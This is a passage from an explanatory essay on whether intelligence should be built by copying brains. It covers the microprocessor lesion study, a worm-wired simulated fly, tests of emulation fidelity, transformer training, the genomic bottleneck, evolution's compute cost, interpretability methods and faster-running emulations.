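Jonas and Kording had earlier written a program that sorts the cells in a connectome into types by their connections. Applied to the part of the chip that holds three of the registers, it picked out the transistors that store a bit and others that control traffic between the registers and a shared data line. Those groups are real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the program's "types" mix up a transistor's physical makeup with its position in the circuit.

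Neurologists learn what parts of the brain do from patients who have lost them, so the researchers damaged the chip one transistor at a time. They forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether the chip still drew a game's first picture. Damage to 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, and damage to 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, so one of them is slightly off.)

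A transistor can do a general job, such as addition, and still crash only Donkey Kong when it is removed, so such a crash does not show that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors. Suppose the transistor carries a 1 into the next column when the chip adds binary numbers. Suppose also that Pitfall begins by adding 1 and 2, which needs no carry (01 + 10 = 11), and Donkey Kong begins by adding 1 and 1, which does (01 + 01 = 10). Without the carry, Donkey Kong gets 0 instead of 2 and crashes, while Pitfall runs normally. Testing the chip with a different set of games could have given the same transistor a different label.

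Vision researchers often plot how fast a neuron fires against the brightness of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording did the same for each transistor, using the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightnesses. None of the five clearest examples they show is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. The pattern probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

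They then looked for correlations among 64 transistors while the chip ran Space Invaders. Most pairs were almost unrelated, but the group as a whole was far from independent. For example, if A and B are coin tosses and C is 1 whenever they differ, any two of the three look unrelated, yet any two determine the third. Real neurons also show weak correlations in pairs and strong ones in groups, and researchers often take this as a clue to how neurons cooperate. The chip shows the same pattern even though its parts interact in a very simple way.

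Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over patches of the chip and got rhythms that resembled brain waves and differed from patch to patch, but these were by-products of the computation. Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another, did a little better on five such patches. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, a register used in arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

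The researchers also compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six signals, choosing six by hand because it gave the clearest results. They compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the six followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. Of all the results, this comes closest to describing how the chip works, but somebody who knew only about the clock and the memory signal would not know that the chip carries out a list of instructions.

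The methods all failed for the same reason. They showed which parts of the chip's activity were correlated, or which components a game needed in order to start. Explaining the chip requires knowing what operation each component performs and how those operations combine into a program, and none of the methods was designed to identify operations.

### Was the chip a fair test?

Neuroscientists were divided. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some of the audience at a workshop told Jonas that they had thought of the same experiment ten years earlier. Brown (2014) had imagined a similar one in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, in which a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer and finds that the ones with faulty displays all have damaged video cards. She has learned which part the display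 depends on, but not how the computer works.

One objection is that a chip is very unlike a brain. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel and have thousands of inputs each, and they evolved, whereas a small team of engineers designed the chip. Jonas and Kording accept this but argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has one kind of part, few modules and no randomness. Their case is weaker for the damage experiment. Neurologists usually study the loss of a whole region, and a brain region is probably more specialised than a transistor. Jonas and Kording accept that destroying the entire graphics chip would show where graphics happen, but deny that this would amount to understanding.

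The Stanford commentary *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that a chip can be described module by module, whereas nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has a hierarchy. If it has none, the kind of explanation that satisfies engineers may not exist for brains, and a method that fails on the chip could still be useful in neuroscience.

A better objection is that Jonas and Kording used the methods without any hypothesis about what the chip was doing. They concede that theory would have helped, since knowing that processors contain adders would have let them look for one. They could also have replaced the games with a program that only adds, so that a damaged adder would produce a wrong sum. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues suggests how much a specific question matters. Silencing its cells one by one was informative because the team looked at a single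 function, feeding, whereas a game's start-up involves nearly everything the chip can do.

Relying on hypotheses is also risky. According to *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), researchers who test their methods on systems with simple, known answers may end up with methods that find only the simple mechanisms they already expect.

Supporters of copying can also reply that a perfect copy allows unlimited experiments, and that Jonas and Kording did only a few. Jonas and Kording agree that the chip is understandable, but argue that neuroscientists "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking". Someone with unlimited access still has to work out which experiments to do. If either of two transistors is enough for some job, damaging each one alone has no effect, and this may be true of some of the 1,565 apparently useless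 transistors. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, add that damage in one part of a brain can change activity in distant parts that have no direct connection to it. Even damaging every part one at a time can therefore give misleading results.

Testing every pair of the chip's 3,510 transistors would take about 6.2 million lesions, and testing every set of three would take about 7.2 billion. A human brain has 24 million times as many neurons as the chip has transistors. An exact copy lets researchers test an explanation quickly, but they still have to come up with the explanation.

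### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In March 2026, Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Brunton's team at the University of Washington had by then been working for about three months on a worm-fly hybrid that was plainly not an upload. They posted their results two weeks after the announcement, and *eLife* published them with reviewers' comments in August. They called the hybrid a digital sphinx, after the mythical animal with a human head and a lion's body.

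The body is a physical simulation of a fruit fly. Its sensory signals go into a simulated nervous system of 302 neurons, wired like the worm's, whose settings stay fixed. An artificial neural network, called the decoder, then converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. Brunton's team trained the decoder by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The score depended on how closely the legs' movements matched those of real flies. After training, the sphinx walked like a fly, even though worms have no legs.

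The decoder did the work. Brunton and colleagues compare the worm's network to the reservoir in reservoir computing, where a fixed network, often a random one, turns its input into many different signals and only the part that reads them learns. Some school trigonometry shows why such a reader can be so effective. Suppose that one of the network's signals rises and falls as sin t and another as cos t, and that a leg has to swing in the same rhythm but at a different moment, given by φ. Then:

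sin(t + φ) = cos φ · sin t + sin φ · cos t

A simple decoder needs only two numbers for each leg, cos φ and sin φ, where φ is the leg's phase. A walking fly typically moves three legs together while the other three stand, so φ is 0 for one group and half a cycle for the other. The two numbers are then 1 and 0 for each leg in the first group, and −1 and 0 for each leg in the second. The sphinx's decoder is more complicated, but the example shows that a decoder can produce a walking rhythm from any network with a steady beat, whatever the beat was originally for.

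Brunton and colleagues wrote that a randomly connected network would work equally well. They had not tested this in the version that *eLife* reviewed, and one reviewer asked them to do so by replacing the worm connectome with a random network, a shuffled worm connectome, or some other simple system. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that other modellers should run the same control on their own fly models. Without this control, the claim that the worm's network contributed nothing specific is still a guess. The main result doesn't depend on the control, because one example is enough to prove that a model can walk like a fly without a fly's wiring.

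Two of the reviewers doubted that guess. Worms move by sending waves along the body, and flies probably use rhythm-generating circuits to walk, so the decoder may have adapted a real worm rhythm to legs. One of them suspected that this would be harder with behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. If so, the sphinx is strong evidence against trusting a lifelike walk but weaker evidence against trusting lifelike navigation.

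### When training hides mistakes

Brunton's team had to design their own set-up for the sphinx because, as a reviewer noted, Eon Systems had not released enough detail about its fly to copy. By the company's own account, ready-made controllers move its fly's legs. The warning applies more directly to the controller that Jin and colleagues built from the fly's wiring and trained to walk, because its training could also make up for errors in the wiring.

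Jin's team compared the real wiring with two controls, an ordinary artificial network and a scrambled version of the wiring. When the simulated fly walked straight at 2 centimetres per second, its heading was off by an average of 5.0 degrees with the real wiring, 6.8 with the ordinary network and 7.8 with the scrambled wiring. In the fastest turns, the errors were 8.3, 13.9 and 13.6 degrees. The real wiring had the smallest error in both cases, but the scrambled network also learned to walk.

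Their model also treats glutamate as excitatory. That is probably wrong for much of the fly's brain, since the same assumption made the untrained model of Shiu and colleagues less accurate. Jin's fly, which had trained parameters for each neuron, walked well anyway. Training can therefore hide a biological error that would show up in an untrained model.

Training a model can still be reasonable. A reviewer pointed out that modellers defend it as a stand-in for the tuning that happens while an animal develops. Lappalainen and colleagues trained their visual model too, but then checked its cells against recordings that had not been used in training. The sphinx can't be checked this way because the worm's neurons have no counterparts in a fly.

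Brunton and colleagues set two conditions for a useful model of behaviour. Modellers should build it from detailed biological data, and they should keep testing its predictions in animals and correct the model when it fails. The reviewers supported the second condition. One found the first harder to apply, because nobody knows which quantities to measure or how finely, and cited Blue Brain as a warning that more detail may not bring more insight.

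### Evidence that a model is a copy

The sphinx has high behavioural fidelity to a fly, at least when walking, but its nervous system has no biological fidelity to one. The simulated chip has both kinds of fidelity, yet its investigators still could not explain how it works. So a convincing video does not prove that a model is a copy, and people may not understand a model even if it is proven to be one.

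Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of fidelity with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain, and a film of a walking fly likewise contains far too little to determine the fly's.

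One reviewer asked how Brunton's team could have told that their model was meaningless if they had not known from the start. Better evidence would come from comparing activity inside the model with activity in the animal. Modellers can fit the model to some recordings of the animal's neurons and check whether it predicts the rest. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the first standard benchmarks of this kind now exist. They give a model the neurons' past activity and wiring, then score its predictions of what the neurons do next. Passing such a test still does not prove that a model is meaningful, as the networks trained only on worm recordings show.

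A harder test is to switch a neuron on or off in both the model and the animal and compare the effects. Minnick and colleagues tested the pathways of their untrained fly model this way, comparing the results with published experiments on living flies. They wrote down their criteria for success beforehand. When they stimulated the sugar neurons, the feeding neuron MN9 fired 1.9 times a second. Adding strong input from the bitter neurons cut that to 0.02 times a second, as expected.

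They applied the thresholds strictly. With some background activity in the network, a steering neuron reduced the drive to the legs on its own side, as it does in flies, but the reduction fell 0.004 spikes per second short of the threshold, so they counted it as a miss.

The result also had to disappear when the wiring was scrambled. One pathway, from a visual cell called LC10a, carried its signal well, but it did so in the scrambled network too, so it did not count.

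Comparisons between real and scrambled wiring depend heavily on how the wiring is scrambled. If neuron A connects to B and C connects to D, a program can swap the targets, so that A connects to D and C to B. This changes the neurons' partners but keeps each neuron's number of inputs and outputs the same. Real wiring can beat a completely random network much more easily, because such a network also lacks the fly's mix of well-connected and poorly connected cells. Guan and colleagues cite work in which the apparent advantage of real wiring in trained networks largely disappeared once researchers compared it with networks scrambled by swapping.

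Guan's own study of the leg circuits shows how to make the comparison fair. Each scrambled network got the same search through 132 settings as the real one, so the real wiring could not win just because the model had been tuned for it. In another test, swapping inputs between opposing groups of motor neurons abolished the legs' coordination. As a control, the researchers made similar swaps within each group, which kept 81 to 96 per cent of the original coordination score. The loss therefore came from sending signals to the wrong muscles, not from swapping itself.

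Cutting off a simulated animal's senses also helps to test its behaviour. Minnick's team replayed the leg commands of their simulated flies with the senses switched off, and the flies reached 2 per cent of the odour sources instead of 95, because their route depended on what they smelled along the way. The Beat Saber fly that Mineault examined could play only the song it had trained on, so it would presumably have done about as well without vision.

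An emulated human's behaviour would also have to match that of one particular person. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose a large battery of tests, from spike timing to mazes, memory and language. The emulation's scores should match the original person's instead of being as high as possible, so if the person was dyslexic, the emulation should be too. They also suggest running variants of the emulation with, for example, shorter time steps, since steps that are too long can make neurons fire together when they shouldn't. They consider even a comprehensive battery necessary but not sufficient. They also acknowledge that losing a body might change someone's personality, so a mismatch would not always mean the emulation was inaccurate.

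There are no agreed standards yet. Zanichelli and colleagues propose seven minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation: an accurate connectome, roughly the whole body's neurons, diverse cell types, connections that can grow and disappear, neurons divided into compartments, interacting neuromodulators, and time steps of microseconds or less. They stress that a model could meet all seven and still be inaccurate. The list also assumes that these are the details that matter, though they elsewhere call that a strictly empirical question. Shiu's model of the fly brain, whose neurons have no shape and whose synapses never change, meets at most one of the seven requirements, yet it correctly predicted what living flies would do in most of the tests. Shiu co-wrote the proposal with Zanichelli and three others.

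## Large AI models: intelligence built without copying a brain

The people who modelled worms and flies started with an animal's wiring and asked what else a working model needs, whereas the companies behind the strongest AI started with hardly any biology. These companies' AI systems are now the main evidence on whether to reuse the structure that evolution produced or start from scratch.

Large AI models contain no map of any brain, yet they have helped to solve major problems in mathematics. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and that no method can use fewer. Researchers had been lowering the exponent for decades, and many expected it to reach 2. In the same month, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)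 report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' skills at AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), who want AI to draw more on neuroscience, acknowledge in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that large language models pass professional examinations and write working software.

### Uniform layers and backpropagation

Most leading models are transformers, a kind of artificial neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each piece of a text, usually a word or part of one, into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through dozens of layers of the same design. In each layer, a step called attention lets every piece take in information from the pieces before it, and a second step transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every piece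 that could come next.

A brain is far less uniform than a transformer. Even a fly has thousands of types of neuron, while a transformer's units differ mainly in their connection strengths. Each piece of text also passes through a transformer's layers in one direction, whereas the cortex, according to Zador and colleagues, has at least as many connections running back from later areas to earlier ones as running forward. The units are also much simpler than biological neurons. Quanta Magazine reports that an artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of a single one.

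Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text, and its developers track a score called the loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the loss as a measure of how well the model compresses text. Binz's team used the same kind of score for Centaur. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model for solving problems, writing code and being a useful assistant.

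Both stages change the connection strengths by a method called backpropagation. Take a chain of two connections with strengths u = 0.5 and v = 2, an input of 1, and a desired output of 2. The actual output is

y = u × v × 1 = 1

and the squared error is (1 − 2)² = 1. Calculus gives the rate at which the error changes as each strength rises:

for u: 2(y − 2) × v = −4

for v: 2(y − 2) × u = −1

Both rates are negative, so raising either strength reduces the error. Raising each by a tenth of the size of its rate gives u = 0.9 and v = 2.1, and the output becomes 1.89. Training a large model repeats this kind of step over billions of connections until the model's predictions stop improving.

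The rate for u contains v, so correcting the first connection requires the strength of the second, which lies further along the chain. A program can look that up, but a synapse has no obvious way to get the strength of a connection on the far side of the next cell, because spikes travel only away from the synapse. Arbib (2025), in *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, calls backpropagation crucial to the new AI but non-biological.

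The models are also trained on far more text than people read. Someone who read two hours a day for sixty years would read about 650 million words. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which Centaur is built on, using about 15 trillion words and word fragments, more than ten thousand times as much.

### What AI took from neuroscience

The basic unit came from McCulloch and Pitts. The idea of learning by adjusting connections owes much to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that pathways in the brain strengthen with use. Frank Rosenblatt combined the two ideas in 1958 in the perceptron, a machine that changed its connection strengths whenever it guessed wrong.

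Convolutional networks also borrow their layered design from the brain. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that signals in a cat's visual system pass through layers of cells that respond to increasingly complex features, from lines to whole shapes. In a convolutional network, a small detector slides across an image and applies the same few connection strengths everywhere. A detector three pixels wide and three high needs nine strengths, while a unit connected to every pixel of a one-megapixel image needs a million. The network can reuse the same detector because an edge looks the same wherever it appears in the image.

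Replay is another idea that AI borrowed from the brain. During sleep, the hippocampus, which learns single episodes quickly, repeats its activity so that the slower-learning cortex can absorb the memories. DeepMind's 2015 game-playing network stored its recent moves and trained on them again in random order, a method DeepMind described as biologically inspired. The network used reinforcement learning, which grew out of research on how animals learn from rewards.

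Today's language models draw less on the brain. Zador and colleagues now trace the transformer's attention mechanism to the cortical principle of giving limited resources to the most relevant input. In 2023 an overlapping group said only that the brain's attention had loosely inspired the mechanism. The weaker claim seems right, because a transformer doesn't ration its resources but compares each piece of text with every earlier piece.

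All these borrowed ideas came from simplified accounts of what some part of the brain does, which is Arbib's approach, and none required copying a brain.

### Aircraft and birds

In *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that only a machine built on the brain's principles can match human abilities. Aircraft fly without flapping their wings, which might suggest that an intelligent machine need not resemble a brain. Zador replies that an aircraft is faster than a bird and carries more, but cannot dive into water for a fish or swoop silently onto a mouse. He argues that what people call general intelligence is likewise a particular set of human abilities, as specialised as a bird's.

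Part of this argument now looks outdated. In 2019 Zador thought that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. He also thought that a mouse was the sensible first target, because the neocortex evolved long before humans did and the step from mouse to human might therefore be small. Developers instead built models that reached expert level in mathematics without ever matching a mouse at finding food or escaping a cat. Zador had listed reasoning and language among the abilities that need a brain-like machine, so either he was wrong about them or transformers already have the principles that matter.

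Large AI models do some human tasks better than any human and do others badly, much as a jet flies faster than a gull but cannot land on a mast.

The history of flight also shows how to borrow usefully from nature. The Wright brothers noticed that birds balance by twisting the tips of their wings, so they built gliders with wings that twisted but didn't flap. The machines in Yudkowsky's comparison copied the wrong features, feathers and a beak. To borrow a single feature, a builder has to know what it does for the bird.

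### What animals have at birth

Zador's argument about data is stronger. One system for answering questions about pictures was trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who asked a question every second without sleeping would need almost four months to collect as many, and children don't learn that way. Many animals need to learn very little. A colt walks within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. When mice of one species raised the pups of another, the pups grew up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

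Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate. The learning happened through evolution, and each animal inherits a brain that is already highly organised. Natural selection favours innate ability. Suppose one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth, while another starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. If the adults are equally good, the first species loses fewer young and breeds sooner.

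But an animal inherits its wiring through its genome, and the genome is small. The human genome has 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits

or about 0.75 gigabytes. A list that named the target of each of the brain's 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses, at 37 bits apiece, would need

6 × 10¹⁴ × 37 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁶ bits

The list is more than 3 million times too long to fit in the genome, even if the whole genome described only the brain. Zador uses a rounder count of 10¹⁴ synapses and gets 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (De Domenico, 2025) uses a less efficient code and gets 1.3 × 10¹⁶ bits. The genome falls far short in every estimate, and Zador calls this shortfall the genomic bottleneck.

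The worm's genome, by contrast, has ample room for a list of the animal's wiring. It holds about 2 × 10⁸ bits, and a table with one bit for each possible pair of the worm's 302 neurons needs only 91,204. But the wiring varies from worm to worm, so worms don't copy such a list exactly either.

Evolution gets around the bottleneck by passing on rules for growth. If a million neurons sit in a grid, each connected to its four nearest neighbours, listing the connections takes about 80 million bits, but the rule fits in one short sentence. Real rules are more complex, and many depend on molecules on the cells' surfaces that help growing axons find their partners.

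Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether rules this compact could produce a network that works from the start. They used a network that reads handwritten digits and has about 600,000 connection strengths. They gave each of its neurons a label of 0s and 1s representing surface molecules. A second network, with only about 2,000 numbers, took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small one to the result, used it to rebuild the large one, and repeated the cycle.

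The rebuilt network recognised 94 per cent of new digits before any further training, against 98 per cent for a fully trained network and 10 per cent for guessing. When the researchers shuffled its connection strengths, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. With 1,038-fold compression, the rebuilt network still recognised 79 per cent.

Zador had also hoped that compressing a network would keep only its most general features, so that it would learn new tasks faster. The evidence is mixed. Compression gave the networks a better start but did not speed up their learning. A network built from compressed rules for recognising digits learned to recognise clothes more slowly than one that started from random connection strengths. In a larger network trained on colour photographs, the compressed rules for the first two layers helped with pictures of house numbers more than copying those layers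 directly did. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applied the method to a network made of repeating modules. The network learned two memory tasks with orders of magnitude fewer trained numbers, but both tasks were small.

### Copying the rules or the finished circuit

Because of the bottleneck, "the structure that evolution has produced" can refer to two things that a builder could copy. One is the finished circuit, which whole brain emulation copies. It takes at least 10¹⁶ bits to describe and includes a lifetime of learning. The other is the set of rules for growing a circuit, which takes less than a gigabyte.

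Anyone can download a human genome, which encodes rules for growing a brain, but nobody can simulate that growth. An embryo's cells divide, move and respond to one another, and simulating all that chemistry would be much harder than simulating a grown brain's signals. The simulation would produce a newborn's brain, which would still need a body and years of experience. De Domenico adds that the rules don't determine the circuit, because chance and environment also shape it. Someone who hopes to copy a mind without understanding it should therefore copy the finished circuit.

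A researcher who wants better learning machines has more reason to study the rules, but must then work out what they achieve, which is the work that copying was supposed to avoid. Studying the rules might also reveal less than hoped. Hanson suggests on his blog Overcoming Bias that human generality may come from a very large toolbox of mental modules that the brain can connect in many ways, without any grand theory. If so, the genome contains no single principle behind human generality, and builders would have to collect the tools one at a time.

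Zador points out that training an artificial network fills the roles of both evolution and learning. An animal's brain comes from two nested processes: selection shapes the genome over generations, and each individual learns within its lifetime. A network that starts from random connection strengths has to get everything from training. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning".

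### The cost of evolution's search

The argument for reuse assumes that evolution's search took too much computation to repeat. Two well-known estimates suggest that it did. In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that re-running a billion years of nervous system evolution in a single year would take a computer capable of between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how much detail the simulated neurons need.

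Ajeya Cotra produced a single figure in a 2020 report that used biology to forecast AI. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment, each with a nervous system about as powerful as a small worm's:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations

By comparison, Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that these included models that advanced the frontier, and he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. A total of 10²⁶ operations is 10¹⁵ times smaller than Cotra's figure for evolution.

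It is larger than a rough figure for one childhood. If each of the brain's synapses passes on one signal per second, and each signal counts as one operation, then twenty years take

6 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 1 per second × 6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 4 × 10²³ operations

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would be about 250 times that. But the comparison depends heavily on what counts as an operation. Simulating the same childhood with the most detailed neurons in the 2008 roadmap's table would take more than 10²⁹ operations.

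backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure includes the reinforcement learning stage, but a reply in the thread points out that the word "most" allows for the largest models to exceed it. A total for one model's training presumably also leaves out the failed experiments and earlier models from which the company learned how to do it. Even if those used a thousand times as much computation, the sum would still be a trillion times smaller than Cotra's figure.

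The gap probably exists mainly because evolution searches so inefficiently. Selection provides very little information, only how many offspring each individual had, while backpropagation computes, at every step, which way to adjust each connection. Natural selection also did not specifically favor intelligence, and most of the creatures in Cotra's count were worms.

Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that Earth's history may make intelligence look easier to evolve than it is, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it evolved. If evolution produces intelligent life on only one suitable planet in a million, a blind search for intelligence would typically take a million times as much trial and error as Earth's history suggests. A finished brain would then be even more valuable to anyone whose only alternative was such a search, but AI companies had a better alternative.

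### Reusing intelligence through writing

Defenders of reuse can reply that these companies did copy something evolved, because they trained their models on text written by people, whose brains evolved. The models therefore began with the results of evolution's search without repeating it. On this view, the 10²⁶ operations used in training are only the last part of a much larger total that includes that search.

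The genomic bottleneck supports this reply. Writing can pass on detailed knowledge that a genome cannot, and in his lecture slides *Critique of Pure Learning*, Zador attributes human success to culture, which "breaks the genomic bottleneck". Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion pieces of text, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits if each piece averages four letters, which is some 80,000 times the capacity of the genome. In the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google similarly argues that much of what we admire as human intelligence, such as organ transplants or flights to the moon, is achieved by groups and is beyond any individual.

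I think the reply is right, but anyone who makes it accepts the original claim. The argument for reuse was that builders should copy the brain's computational structure. Text contains what brains produced and very little about how they are wired, so a model trained on it is closer to what the roadmap calls a simulation than to an emulation. The success of these models shows that evolved intelligence can be reused without copying the brain's machinery.

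AI models also don't need human examples for everything. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and became stronger than any human. Board games are small and have exact rules, so this doesn't show that a model could learn language or physics the same way. But it does show that learning systems can go beyond what people have achieved, as the proof about multiplying tables also suggests. A cleaner test would be to train a large model on sensory data alone, with no human writing, and see how much it learns with the same 10²⁶ operations.

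### Movement, learning and energy

Zador and his allies argue that the abilities AI still lacks are the ones brains evolved to provide. In their programme, NeuroAI, researchers study biological intelligence for principles that could improve AI, and use AI to study brains. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from the living animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. They wrote that no AI system was then close to passing.

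*NeuroAI and Beyond*, a 2026 paper, repeats the complaint that AI can pass the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes. It attributes this to models learning from fixed collections of data, while animals learn by acting in the world and seeing what happens. It adds that an animal's body does some of the work, since tendons store and release energy without instructions from the brain. The gap is narrowing. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. Google DeepMind did this without first building an artificial mouse, though the task is easier than making an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, one of the paper's tests.

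A clearer weakness is that most deployed models stop learning when training ends. They can look up documents and refer back to earlier parts of a long conversation, but neither changes what they know in the long run. Brains solve this with separate systems that learn at different speeds, the hippocampus within one or a few exposures and the cortex over years. NeuroAI researchers want to build something similar.

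Zador and colleagues compare the roughly 50 gigawatt-hours it takes to train a frontier model with the 20 watts a brain uses. A brain running for twenty years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, so one training run would power some 14,000 brains from birth to adulthood. This comparison favors the brain because a single trained model serves millions of people, and Arbib suggests that energy per user is the useful measure. There is also no agreement on whether the brain's total should include the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that came before it. Still, the gap in the energy needed to run them is a good reason to develop neuromorphic hardware.

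These proposals are mostly for extracting principles, so they support Arbib's approach more than whole brain emulation. The 2026 roadmap does include copies, starting with a coarse twin of the mouse brain within five years, but they are meant as test beds for studying how wiring supports behaviour.

### Complete access and partial understanding

Arbib's warning also applies to large AI models. Their developers have far more access to these models than neuroscientists have to a brain. They know the network's design, the rule that trained it and the exact strength of every connection, and they can record every unit's activity, change anything and run the same input again. Yet nobody designed the circuits that training produced, and the developers understand them only in part.

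In 2025, Arbib asked whether "overly isomorphic" digital twins of the brain, meaning copies that match their originals too closely, would bring any understanding of how the brain works, however well researchers trained them. Like Borges, he distinguished the map from the territory. In a large language model, the file of connection strengths is both map and territory because it is the model itself, yet researchers who have that file still haven't settled how the model works.

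Interpretability researchers try to find out how these models work, and *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) accuses them of repeating the mistakes of the microprocessor study. It argues that their methods map correlations in systems whose design assumptions nobody has specified. This criticism is fair for some methods. For example, a probing classifier is a small program that learns to detect some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's internal activity. It can succeed even if the model never uses that information.

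The charge is less fair to activation patching, which the same paper criticises. A researcher records the activity in one part of the model while it processes "The capital of France is", inserts that activity while the model processes "The capital of Italy is", and checks whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. This tests causes, as switching on a neuron in a fly does. Like damaging the chip, though, it shows which parts matter but not what they do.

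In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps between a model's input and its output. When their model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. The tracing identified an operation, which none of the methods applied to the chip had done, and showed that the model's own explanation was wrong. But the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even then it captured only a fraction of the computation. Understanding that fraction took a few hours of human work for a prompt of a few dozen words.

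## From a copied human brain to higher-than-human intelligence

Developers have made large AI models more capable year after year while understanding only part of how they work. The last step in the argument for reuse is a similar hope that engineers could improve a copy of a human brain once it was running. Nobody has such a copy, so the argument depends on what an owner could do with one.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, accepts that an emulated human brain would be as intelligent as a human, at least if we judge intelligence by behaviour. He doubts that emulation alone would lead to higher-than-human intelligence. He calls a method of making intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably is, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Having children is not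 obviously extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Emulation has the same drawback, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is closer to the original but no more intelligent.

Chalmers still thinks emulations could speed up progress if they ran on faster hardware or in large groups, or if engineers modified them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly distinguished between a mind that thinks faster, many minds working together, and a mind that thinks better.

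### Running a copy faster

An emulation that ran at 1,000 times the speed of a living brain would live through a year in

365.25 × 24 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 8.8 hours

An emulated mathematician running a thousand times faster than a human would gain a year's experience in under nine hours. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy of emulated workers, treats this as a typical speed.

The world outside would seem very slow to her. A week-long laboratory experiment would feel like 19 years, and a colleague's ten-second pause before answering would feel like nearly three hours. Speed would therefore help most in mathematics, programming and other work that needs little besides thought. AI that isn't based on a copied brain is already strong in these fields.

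Whether running a copied human brain faster would make it more intelligent depends partly on definition, and Chalmers stipulates that speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a thousand years of living as a dog, run through at high speed, would produce any human insight. But people, unlike dogs, write down their results and build on them, so a human with a thousand years might well solve a problem that nobody could solve in a lifetime.

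Chalmers also describes an argument from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff that speed could feed on itself. Suppose that emulated engineers design the chips they run on, and that they need two years of their own time to double the speed. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because they now think twice as fast, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

On paper, the speed becomes infinite after four years. Physics sets a limit, and manufacturing would slow the doublings long before they reached it, because factories make chips at ordinary speed. If each new generation took a year to manufacture, the speed could double at most once a year.

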